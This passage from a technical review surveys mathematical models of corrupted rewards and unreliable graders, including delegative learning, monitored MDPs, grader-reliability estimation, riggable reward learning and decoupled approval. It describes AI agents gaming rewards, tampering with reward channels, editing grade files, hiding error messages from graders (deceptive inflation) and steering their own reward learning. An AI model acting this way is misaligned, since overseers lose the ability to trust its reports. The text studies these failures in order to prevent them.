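In the house robot example, the robot can go to the shower, which gives the higher reading, or clean the kitchen. It assigns a probability of 50% to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, the shower reading is correct, and the advisor would go there one time in five. Under the second, the shower reading is corrupt, so the advisor would never go there.

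When the robot picks the hypothesis that the shower reading is corrupt, it cleans without asking, because the advisor might clean under either hypothesis. When it picks the hypothesis that the reading is correct, it plans to shower. That plan fails the check, so the robot hands over to the advisor, who cleans. After 10 such choices, the probability that the reading is correct has fallen to about 10%, and after 20 it is about 1%. The sensor could never have provided this evidence. If the advisor had gone to the shower even once, the robot would have ruled out the hypothesis that the reading was corrupt.

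For any true hypothesis on the list, Kosoy proves that the agent's expected reward comes close to the best possible:

$$\mathrm{EU}^{*}(\gamma)-\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}(\gamma)=O\big((1-\gamma)^{1/4}\big)$$

Here EU is the expected reward, averaged over time so that it lies between 0 and 1. γ determines how much later rewards count, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. If that horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the average loss shrinks to a tenth. In the version without corrupt states, Kosoy shows that the number of delegations grows at most about tenfold for the same increase, so the agent asks for help in a smaller share of its steps as the horizon grows.

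The hidden constant matters in practice. In the 2019 version, it grows slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, that is a factor of at least 1,000. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing unless the horizon exceeded a trillion steps. The algorithm also requires a horizon specified in advance.

The corruption result does not completely rule out tampering with the agent's reward and advice channels, although MIRI (2019), in announcing the paper, summarised it as ensuring that they will never be tampered with, given certain assumptions. The agent may drop the true hypothesis by bad luck, after which the check no longer protects the agent. Kosoy bounds this risk by the dropping threshold, $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, for each hypothesis the agent drops. With ten hypotheses and a horizon of 100 million steps, the total risk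 is at most 9%.

The assumptions about the advisor are a bigger problem. Kosoy calls them unrealistic for humans. She also points out that they make the model unsuitable for studying how AI might prevent catastrophes, because the advisor must be able to avoid every catastrophe without help.

### Is it enough to stay where the advisor would go?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the approach with Kosoy online in June 2019 and doubted that delegation solved the problem of agents gaming their reward. The agent avoids places that the advisor never explores, but the guarantee requires that the advisor never explore anywhere gaming could occur. Shah did not think a guarantee with that requirement was much progress.

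Kosoy replied that avoidance is the right response to corruption. If an agent could scramble a person's brain so that the person gave high rewards, nobody should want it to explore that state. Shah agreed about that case. He still worried that the agent must start with the right hypotheses, and he expected that far more hypotheses would describe capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy answered that any system powerful enough to matter would have to model people in detail anyway, so modelling the advisor would not make its task much harder.

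Shah also described an agent that builds a complicated gadget to make paperclips. The advisor does not realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will convert everything it can reach. Kosoy answered that a sensible advisor does not build things they do not understand, so the agent couldn't build them either. For complicated plans, the advisor would write down their reasoning in a diary before acting, and the agent would have to produce an explanation like one the advisor might write. Kosoy conceded that this is not enough to prevent manipulation, since the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it.

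Kosoy seems clearly right about scrambled judgement. The drawback of avoidance is that it misses good outcomes that the advisor would never have pursued. The regret bound does not include this loss, because it assumes that the advisor already takes a nearly optimal action some of the time. If the advisor is incapable of the best course of action, the theorem does not apply.

### Corruption that comes in degrees

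The proof also treats every state as either sound or corrupt. But a tired or flattered advisor may be only slightly unreliable, and even a careful one will occasionally end up in such states. In the exchange with Shah, Kosoy accepted that the model was extremely simplified in this respect.

The first model, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, was stricter still. The agent does not see the reward at all and has to infer it from the advisor. The advisor must avoid corruption as if the agent would follow the worst possible policy ever after if corruption occurred. Kosoy considered this requirement much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs the agent may have learned enough to detect it and carry on without the advisor.

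Kosoy later worked out a graded version for the same setting. In a partly corrupt state, the advisor may underestimate the harm of bad actions by a fixed amount. The agent can still learn if the advisor overestimated the harm of the steps into that state by at least as much as they underestimate harm afterwards, with later steps counting less. The longer the lapse lasts, the more cautious the advisor must have been beforehand.

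In the discussion with Shah, Kosoy also suggested combining delegation with quantilisation, using the advisor's policy in place of the human demonstrations. The agent's rate of entering corrupt states could then exceed the advisor's by only a limited factor. Kosoy offered this as a research direction and had not proved a theorem about it.

### Rewards that are either true or visibly missing

Monitored Markov decision processes, developed in 2024 and 2025, model a milder problem, in which the agent may not see its reward but never sees a false one. A second process, the monitor, runs alongside the environment and determines whether the agent sees the true reward or a blank. The monitor has its own states, such as the battery level of a measuring device or the location of an expert, and the agent's actions can change them. Rewards the agent does not see still count towards its performance.

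*Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) explains why standard exploration fails here. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the other. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has pushed a button that turns monitoring on, and it loses 1 point for each step that monitoring stays on. Many algorithms explore by assuming that anything untried is excellent until experience corrects them. With monitoring off, that correction never comes and the estimates for both coins stay inflated, so the agent keeps taking the nearer, smaller coin and has no reason to push the button.

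The best policy is to take the large coin with monitoring off, but the agent has to accept the penalty for monitoring at least once to discover this. Posterior sampling, which Kosoy's algorithm builds on, has the same weakness because it only takes actions that are optimal under some hypothesis, and pushing the button is optimal under none.

Parisi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that separates exploring from earning reward. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each joint state of the environment and monitor. It takes the least-tried state-action pair as its goal and divides the logarithm of the elapsed time by that pair's count. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores enough to have tried every pair about ten times by step 10,000 and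 about 14 times by step one million. Taking the large coin with monitoring on counts as a separate pair from taking it with monitoring off, so the agent eventually tries both and sees the reward.

This leads to an optimal policy if the agent can reach every combination and can observe every reward under some circumstances. If even one reward is never observable, no algorithm can guarantee to find the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives a substitute goal for this case. Consider all the environments that match everything the agent could ever observe, and differ only in the rewards it can never see. Call the worst of them $M_\downarrow$, in which each of those rewards has its lowest possible value. The minimax-optimal policy is the best policy for that environment:

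$$\pi_\downarrow \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{M_\downarrow}(s)$$

where $V^\pi_M(s)$ is the long-run reward of policy π in environment $M$ from state $s$. The earlier agent that avoided the left-hand path, in case a snake was there, followed this policy. If every reward is observable somewhere, only one environment fits, and the policy is simply the optimal one.

Pessimism can stop the agent from finding out that a reward is observable. The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* therefore alternates between searching for rewards it has not yet observed and following the best policy it knows while assuming the worst about any reward it still hasn't seen. The paper proves that the number of steps the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

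Kosoy's method of replacing corrupt states is stricter than this kind of pessimism. A minimax-optimal agent may walk through a room where it cannot see its reward if something good enough is on the other side, but Kosoy's agent must treat a possibly corrupt room as a place it can never leave. The difference makes sense because a corrupted advisor might do lasting damage, whereas a missing reward does not.

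### What would play these parts in language-model training

A learner cannot confirm any of these assumptions from its own feedback, so developers would have to justify them in some other way.

| Setting | What has to be true | Possible counterpart in language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | Each state is observable from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states | Graders outside the conversation, with a known limit on how many the model has misled |
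| Delegative learning | The advisor never enters corrupt states and sometimes acts nearly optimally | A trusted person or model that can take over the task |
| Monitored processes | Every visible reward is true | Graders or programs that give a correct verdict or none at all |

A conversation in which the model has already misled the user who will rate it resembles a corrupt state. Someone who runs the model's code without having read its claims about the code judges the work from outside that conversation. A safe state might be one in which the rater is a specialist with an answer key and plenty of time. Decoupled approval, which researchers have tried in simulated environments, applies a similar idea to the agent's actions.

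This helps less against the gaming of reward models. Several reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to overrate the same padded answers, and graders often share tastes. If five graders each misjudge 20% of answers, their majority is wrong about 6% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they all misjudge the same answers. The policy can then learn to write more of the answers they all misjudge.

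The KL penalty already does a little of what an advisor would do, but it limits an average over responses, while Kosoy's rule checks every action. The rule also depends on actions that the advisor would *never* take. A language model in the advisor's role gives almost every piece of text some probability, however small, so developers would need a cut-off, and the advisor would sometimes cross it. The rule seems more practical for tasks with tools. A conscientious programmer who takes over a coding task does not edit the file that stores its grade, and that would be evidence against any hypothesis under which editing the file is a legitimate way to score. (Experiments have given language models the opportunity to do exactly this.)

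Audits like those of Moya and colleagues come close to a truthful monitor, because each audit gives a correct verdict and the developers can leave most responses unaudited. A training program could plan which responses to send for expensive review, much as the agent in the corridor has to decide when the button is worth pressing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, as researchers usually formalise it, does not allow for such choices, because it treats human guidance as either always available or never available.

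Human graders break the assumption of truthfulness whenever they guess, because a guess looks the same as any other score. Developers could let them answer "cannot tell". If developers treat that as the lowest score, as the minimax approach would suggest, the model learns to avoid work that nobody can check, including correct work. If they leave responses marked "cannot tell" out of training, the model is neither directly rewarded nor penalized for them. Both options rely on graders noticing when they cannot judge a response, which is harder when the response is wrong but persuasive.

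## Mathematical models of graders who are mistaken, misled or influenced

Apart from Kosoy's graded version, the proofs so far treat each source as either sound or corrupt in a given state. Human graders are rarely entirely one or the other. A grader may know a lot about economics but little about music, or may judge carefully from a log that omits the error. Models of such graders let a learner keep a doubtful judgement and infer what it is evidence for.

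### Estimating how reliable each grader is

Researchers usually give every grader the same β, as if they were all one person. But Freedman and colleagues point out that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known projects, including InstructGPT.

To estimate a separate β for each grader, they use a pair of items that every grader has judged many times. If a grader picks the worse item with probability $P$, the Bradley-Terry formula implies

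$$\beta \times (\text{gap in reward}) = \ln\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

The result is 2.2 for a grader who picks the worse item 10% of the time, and 0.85 for one who picks it 30% of the time. The gap is the same for both graders, so the first grader's β is 2.6 times as large, whatever the size of the gap.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on two simulated graders with β values of 0.01 and 1. They consider its estimates accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. The method can therefore distinguish a careful grader from a careless one, but it can't measure a β as small as 0.01.

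Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each grader a separate β for each category of question, so an economist could have a high β for questions about petrol prices and a low one for questions about jazz. When fitting the reward model, they put the grader's β for that category into the formula for each answer, which weights the answers automatically. If the model currently scores two responses equally, an answer from a grader with β = 2 pulls the scores apart four times as strongly as one from a grader with β = 0.5. Their theory assumes the learner knows each β, but in practice they estimate the values from earlier comparisons.

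### Choosing whom to ask

Once a learner has a β for each grader, it can calculate how much an answer would tell it about the gap between two responses. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, this information is proportional to $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the grader picks the better response. For a gap of 1, the values are:

| β | Chance of picking the better response | Information from one answer |
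|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.005 |

A near-perfect grader reveals little about the size of the gap, as in the example of the professors. Whatever the gap, the most informative grader picks the better response about 92% of the time.

Liu and colleagues choose the question and the grader together. At each step, their algorithm calculates how much each grader's answer to each question would reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters, requests the most useful answer, and refits the model. They prove that the uncertainty eventually becomes as small as any choice of questions and graders could make it. They also conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers to compare answers to legal questions. That advice assumes non-lawyers make random mistakes and don't consistently prefer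 confident wrong answers.

Barnett and colleagues choose the grader whose next answer should leave the smallest error in the learner's beliefs. They look only one answer ahead and do not consider whether asking is worthwhile. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm plans further ahead and also decides when to ask. In their paper-recommendation task, the system can either recommend a conference or question a professor each day. Over 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs each, their algorithm earned more reward than methods that spent the first 50, 100 or 200 days exploring at random, and it learned the most accurate relevance scores. A variant of the algorithm that could choose when to ask but not whom usually failed to identify the best conference.

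### Learning reliability from disagreement

If several people have judged each comparison, developers can estimate their reliability without knowing any of the correct answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with a statistical method that dates from 1979. They assume that each comparison has a correct label, which can be "first response better", "second response better" or "tie". Starting from a first estimate, their program repeats two steps until the results settle:

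1. Given the current reliability estimates, it calculates the probability of each label for each comparison.
2. Given those probabilities, it re-estimates how often each annotator gives each label when a particular label is correct.

The program then drops the comparisons that are most likely ties and weights the rest by how far the reliable annotators agree. If $p$ is the share of votes for one response, with each vote weighted by the annotator's reliability, the agreement score is

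$$s = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The score is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators scores only 0.03. The final weight is $\frac{1}{2}(1+\tanh(s/\lambda))$, where s is the score and λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. An evenly split comparison therefore still has a weight of one half.

Huang and colleagues call the whole procedure reliability-guided preference optimisation. They added it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and to two variants, SimPO and IPO. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two public datasets and measured how often the models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. Compared with the same training on unweighted votes, 32 of 36 benchmark scores rose and four fell slightly.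 Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO.

Some of the largest gains came where training had made the model much worse. Training the Llama model with SimPO on one dataset reduced its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 36.9% to 6.1%. The reliability method raised it to 26.1%, which was still lower than before training. A more typical gain was from 43.7% to 46.6%, for the same model trained with DPO on the other dataset.

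Most of that gain came from estimating the labels, which raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% and so removed many disputed comparisons from training. Weighting the remaining comparisons raised the win rate only from 45.4% to 46.6%. Huang and colleagues also tried using $s$ itself as the weight, which almost ignores three-to-two splits. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, this weighting did no better than ordinary DPO, so discounting disputed comparisons too heavily seems to discard useful feedback.

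### Errors that all graders share

Estimating graders' reliability from how often they agree works when they make mistakes independently. Suppose five annotators judge 100 comparisons, 30 of which include a response with an invented reference. Four annotators always prefer that response, while the fifth looks up the reference and rejects it. All five judge the other 70 correctly.

Huang and colleagues' method treats the annotators' errors as independent. Four people are very unlikely to make the same 30 mistakes independently, so the method's best fit is that those four are always right and the fifth, careful annotator is right 70% of the time. It therefore gives the careful annotator's votes less weight. The 30 wrong labels get an agreement score of 0.39, so they count for more in training than genuine three-to-two splits.

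A separate β for each category of question does not correct errors that all graders share either. Freedman and colleagues assume that all graders have the same reward function and differ only in how noisily they follow it. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption within each category. If everyone prefers invented references, the learner infers that invented references are good. The benchmark gains don't show that shared errors became rarer, because both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and it may have some of the same biases as the annotators. To correct a shared error, the learner needs some model of how the error arises.

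### Graders who see only part of what happened

One cause of shared errors is that graders often don't see everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an AI agent installs software by running commands, and the grader sees only a log of the output. The agent can run a command in a way that discards its error messages.

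After seeing a log $o$, the grader assigns a probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each sequence of events $s$ that could have produced it. Each sequence has a true return $G(s)$, which is its total reward. The grader compares logs by the return they expect under these beliefs, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard training ignores the beliefs and treats each choice as a judgement of what actually happened. If a given sequence of events always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons the training infers

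$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

up to a constant. This is how good the events look to the grader. Lang and colleagues call the difference an overestimation error when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than the true return, and an underestimation error when it is lower. They use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- In deceptive inflation, the policy has a larger average overestimation error and looks better to the grader.
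- In overjustification, the policy has a smaller average underestimation error but a lower true return.

Overjustification means giving up too much to inform the grader. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a one-hour meeting explaining last week's work in detail, when 15 minutes would have been enough, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires that the system intend to deceive anyone.

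Their main theorem compares a truly optimal policy with the policy that looks best to the grader. If neither policy is best by both standards, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average apparent return minus its average true return equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal one, so this difference must be larger for it. It must therefore have a larger overestimation error (deceptive inflation), a smaller underestimation error (overjustification) or both. The theorem also covers DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

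For example, suppose an agent has two installation tasks. The first will fail, and the agent can either leave the error in the log or hide it. The second will succeed, and the agent can either run it silently or produce a long, reassuring log that the user would rather not read.

| What the agent does | True return | How it looks to the grader | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | 0 | 0 | none |
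| Fails and hides the error | −0.1 | 0.9 | overestimated by 1.0 |
| Succeeds silently | 1 | 0.6 | underestimated by 0.4 |
| Succeeds with a long log | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |

The first task shows deceptive inflation. Hiding the error is slightly worse than showing it because the user carries on as if the software works, but training still favours hiding it because the log without errors looks like a success. In the second task, which shows overjustification, the grader suspects that the agent skipped the installation, so training favours the long log even though it lowers the true reward by 0.2.

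Making graders more suspicious reduces one problem and worsens the other. In the first task, hiding failures raises the policy's ratings until the grader is about 91% sure that a clean log conceals a failure. At that point, a genuine success with the same log would look no better than a visible failure. In the second task, the silent installation gets the higher rating only if the grader is more than 80% sure that it took place. In their own versions of these tasks, Lang and colleagues varied the grader's suspicion and the penalties for hidden errors and long logs. The trained policies changed their behaviour where the theory predicted in every setting of the first task and in all but four of the second.

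The problem disappears if graders know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly about its environment, because they then know how often a clean log hides a failure and their ratings are right on average. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. The policy also keeps changing during training, so a grader who learned last month how often clean logs hide failures may be wrong now. Lang and colleagues' model leaves out the possibility that an AI system may tell the grader what it has done. They give the example of an assistant that manages someone's money and falsely reports that the money is growing.

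### Interpreting a rating through the grader's beliefs

If developers know what graders believe when they see each log, they can use the same formula in reverse. In the second task, the grader sees a silent log and believes there is a 60% chance that the installation succeeded and a 40% chance that the agent skipped it. Suppose other comparisons have shown that skipping is worth 0. Then the worth $x$ of a silent success must satisfy

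$$0.6x + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$$

so $x = 1$. The learner now correctly prefers the silent installation to the long log, which is worth 0.8.

This doesn't always work. Lang and colleagues prove that two return functions lead to the same feedback exactly when they differ by a constant plus some element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

Here $\mathbf{B}$ is the table of the grader's beliefs, and Γ converts a reward for each state into a return for each sequence. The expression describes changes to the rewards that leave the grader's expected return the same for every log. If no nonzero change does this, the learner can recover the true return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, however many comparisons the learner collects.

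The first task has this kind of ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched error messages off. If the grader considers both cases equally likely and judges the log to be worth 1, the two kinds of success could each be worth 1. They could also be worth −8 with messages on and 10 with messages off, since both pairs average 1. A learner that settles on the second pair will switch error messages off, which will also hide any failures.

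Lang and colleagues tested their remedy, training that uses the grader's beliefs, with a simulated grader in four cases, two for each task. With standard training, the agent chose the wrong action in all four. With the remedy, it chose the best action in three, but they attribute one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. In the fourth case, the agent still hid its errors. They also constructed an example in which a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than standard training.

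A wrong belief model is another source of error. If the learner assumes that the grader was 80% sure of success instead of 60%, it calculates that a silent success is worth 0.75 and again prefers the long log. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause proportionally small errors in the inferred return. However, the constant of proportionality can be large. For example, if the grader was only 10% sure of success and rated the log 0.1, a learner that assumes 5% will calculate that success is worth 2 when it is worth 1.

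For realistic tasks, nobody could write down a grader's probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features that matter to the grader. They discuss an OpenAI experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The graders watched a video and sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. If developers know what the graders believed, they can treat a good rating as evidence that grasping the ball is good, rather than as evidence that putting the hand in front of it is good.

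For example, suppose a grader cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and how smoothly it moves. They rate one video 1.1, believing the hand grasped the ball and moved with a smoothness of 0.5. They rate another 0.1, believing the hand missed the ball but moved equally smoothly. If each rating is a weighted sum of the two features, grasping has a weight of 1 and smoothness a weight of 0.2. If the hand had really missed in the first video too, the learner would score that video 0.1 despite the grader's rating of 1.1.

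Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the graders' beliefs vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. If graders had believed that every smooth movement ended in a grasp and every rough one in a miss, their ratings couldn't have shown whether they valued smoothness or a successful grasp. This approach also covers graders who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads a whole proof and wrongly believes it is correct.

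Developers can substitute a richer set of features for the grader's exact list if a linear formula translates the richer set into the grader's features in a way that matches the grader's beliefs. The richer set must also leave no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest taking such features from the internal representations of a large language model, but they present this as a preliminary proposal without experiments. Even with a perfect belief model, developers learn only what graders value. To score a run, the training program also needs accurate information about what happened in it. That information may be available if the program has the complete log and the grader saw only an extract, but it is much harder to get if nobody can tell whether a proof is correct.

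### Learning a reward while acting on it

In these models, the agent can affect what graders see, but it can't change what they want or whom the learner asks. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and tries to maximise it at the same time. A learning process here is a rule that gives a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent chooses a policy π to maximise

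$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

It can raise this value by achieving better outcomes or by steering towards histories that select a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker earns a reward of 10, and success as a doctor earns 1. The kind of learning process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents.

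- The process is **riggable** if the agent's choices can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing a parent means choosing the career.
- The process is **unriggable** if that average is the same whatever the agent does. This is the case if all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, because each parent then says "banker" half the time.
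- The process is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, asking either one simply reveals what they both think.

A riggable process can make an agent accept an outcome that is worse under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career the child ends up with. A child who knows that the parents disagree will still ask her, because a banker's reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is higher than a doctor's reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never makes such a sacrifice if the process is unriggable, and that if the process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions will always lead the agent to make one.

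Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead. The process is unriggable because, whatever the agent chooses, each colour has a 50% chance of being the one whose victory is rewarded. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

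Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. Some uninfluenceable process would therefore also lead the chess agent to lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process prevents an agent from steering its own goal, but designers still have to make that goal depend on the right facts.

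### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers choose a default policy, and the agent's reward function becomes the one that the process would have selected if the agent had followed that default:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_{\text{default}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

Here μ is the environment. They explain the idea with an agent that has to maximise whatever reward function someone puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write the reward function itself. If it must instead maximise the one that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

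They tested this with Q-learning in a small grid version of the career example. The father is one square from the start and the mother is two squares away in the opposite direction. Money and a stethoscope are one square away on the other two sides. Collecting the money earns 10 for a banker, collecting the stethoscope earns 1 for a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent is scored on an equal mix of the two careers. The default policy is to go straight to the mother, so her answer defines the true reward. The table compares an ordinary agent with one that uses the counterfactual rule.

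| What the agent believes at the start | Ordinary agent | True reward | Counterfactual agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
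| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows the mother's answer but wastes four steps getting it, because only a real answer changes its reward function. In the second row, the same fact leads it to avoid asking. As long as it hasn't heard "doctor", taking the money counts as half a success, and by its own calculation it earns 4.9.

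The counterfactual rule is hard to use outside such a grid. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers would therefore have to decide a great deal in advance and give up the chance to correct mistakes later. They would also need a definition of events such as "asking a parent" exact enough that an agent couldn't satisfy it in some unintended way.

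A language model trained against a fixed reward model can't change how its reward is determined during that stage. It could do so if developers keep collecting new judgements from people who have been talking to it, since its earlier answers may have changed what those people want. The counterfactual rule would instead use the judgement that the same person would have made after talking to a neutral default model. Because that conversation never took place, developers would have to predict the judgement, and the model could exploit any errors in the prediction.

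## Experiments in simulated environments

In a simulated environment, researchers define the true reward themselves, so they can measure how much of it an agent collects while training on less reliable feedback. They can also choose which fault to build into the feedback, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

### Looking for sudden jumps in reward

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply if the learner can assume something about how true reward is distributed. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true reward changes gradually between similar states, while corrupted reward jumps. The designer supplies a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two states, and their true rewards may differ by no more than that distance:

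$$|R(x)-R(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

If the observed rewards of two states differ by more than this, at least one of the states must be corrupt. To find out which, Mancuso and colleagues make a further assumption: each corrupt state conflicts with more sound states than any sound state conflicts with states of either kind. (They also describe a version that adds up the sizes of the conflicts instead of counting them.) Their algorithm then works as follows:

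1. It counts the conflicts for each state and sorts the states from most to fewest.
2. It goes down the list and marks a state as corrupt if it conflicts with any state not yet marked.
3. It stops at the first state that has no such conflict.

In each corrupt state, the algorithm replaces the observed reward with the lowest value that the sound states allow:

$$\mathrm{lb}(x) = \max_{y\ \text{sound}} \big[R(y) - d(x,y)\big]$$

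Mancuso and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid. The goal in the top left corner has a true reward of 10, and the true reward falls step by step to 6 along the two far edges. The top right and bottom left corners also have a true reward of 6, but their displayed reward is 11. The distance between two cells is the number of moves between them.

The cell to the left of the top right corner shows 7. The two cells are one move apart, so their readings should differ by at most 1, but they differ by 4. The corner conflicts with eight sound cells, while each sound cell conflicts with at most two cells, the faulty corners. The algorithm therefore marks both corners first, which leaves no conflicts. The neighbouring cell gives a lower bound of 7 − 1 = 6 for the top right corner, which equals its true reward.

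The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent that treated its reward readings as accurate went straight to a faulty corner, for an observed return of 73 and a true return of 48. The agent with the detection algorithm earned a true return of 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward. It needed 57,000 episodes to reach that return, compared with 31,410 for the agent trained on the true reward.

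A second grid has two more faulty cells near the best route. The detection algorithm again led to a true return of 64, with 2.08 times as many episodes. This grid violates the smoothness assumption because the added cells are truly worth 6 and lie next to a cell worth 9. Their "lower bound" is 8, which is above their true value. The agent still found the best route, so the method can tolerate some violation of its assumptions, at least in this very small example.

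The guarantee also requires that at least one optimal policy avoid every corrupt state. If an agent checks one episode at a time, each episode must contain enough uncorrupted states for the agent to identify the corrupt ones.

### What distance could serve for text

For a language model, designers would need a measure of distance between responses to a prompt, such that responses close together deserve similar scores. Counting changed words is simple, but changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" alters one word and may make good medical advice dangerous. In that case, the true reward changes as sharply as an erroneous reward would.

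The distance between embeddings is another candidate. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. With this distance, the algorithm could detect when a reward model scores an answer much higher after someone adds a compliment to the reader. However, a correct proof and a proof with one false step may also have very similar embeddings, though their rewards should differ. Designers could permit larger differences in reward, but then few errors would be large enough to detect. Smoothness seems a more reasonable assumption for qualities like tone than for correctness.

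Some errors don't produce jumps. If a reward model adds a tenth of a point for every extra sentence, the score rises gradually, and a policy can keep raising it by writing longer answers without creating a conflict. And if a reward model overrates most answers of a certain kind, the few it scores correctly will have the most conflicts, so the algorithm will mark those as corrupt.

Mancuso and colleagues suggest that future work could learn the distance from experience. A learner that fitted the distance to the observed rewards would have to avoid fitting it to the corrupted ones.

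### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupled feedback to actions. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest immediate approval. The training algorithm ignores later scores.

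Each step of their policy-gradient algorithm, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, works like this:

1. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi$ and carries it out, which leads to a new state $s'$.
2. It independently draws a second action $k$, the query, from the same policy.
3. The supervisor scores the query. The agent receives this score through a channel that $a$ may have corrupted.
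4. The algorithm makes $k$ more or less likely according to the score, and makes no update for $a$.

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same offset to every query. If δ(s,k) is the true approval and $c_{s'}$ is the offset in the new state, the agent sees $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

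where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The second term splits into two factors because the offset depends only on the action taken, and the agent drew the query independently of that action. The last factor is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi(k\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)=\sum_k\nabla\pi(k\mid s)=\nabla 1=0$$

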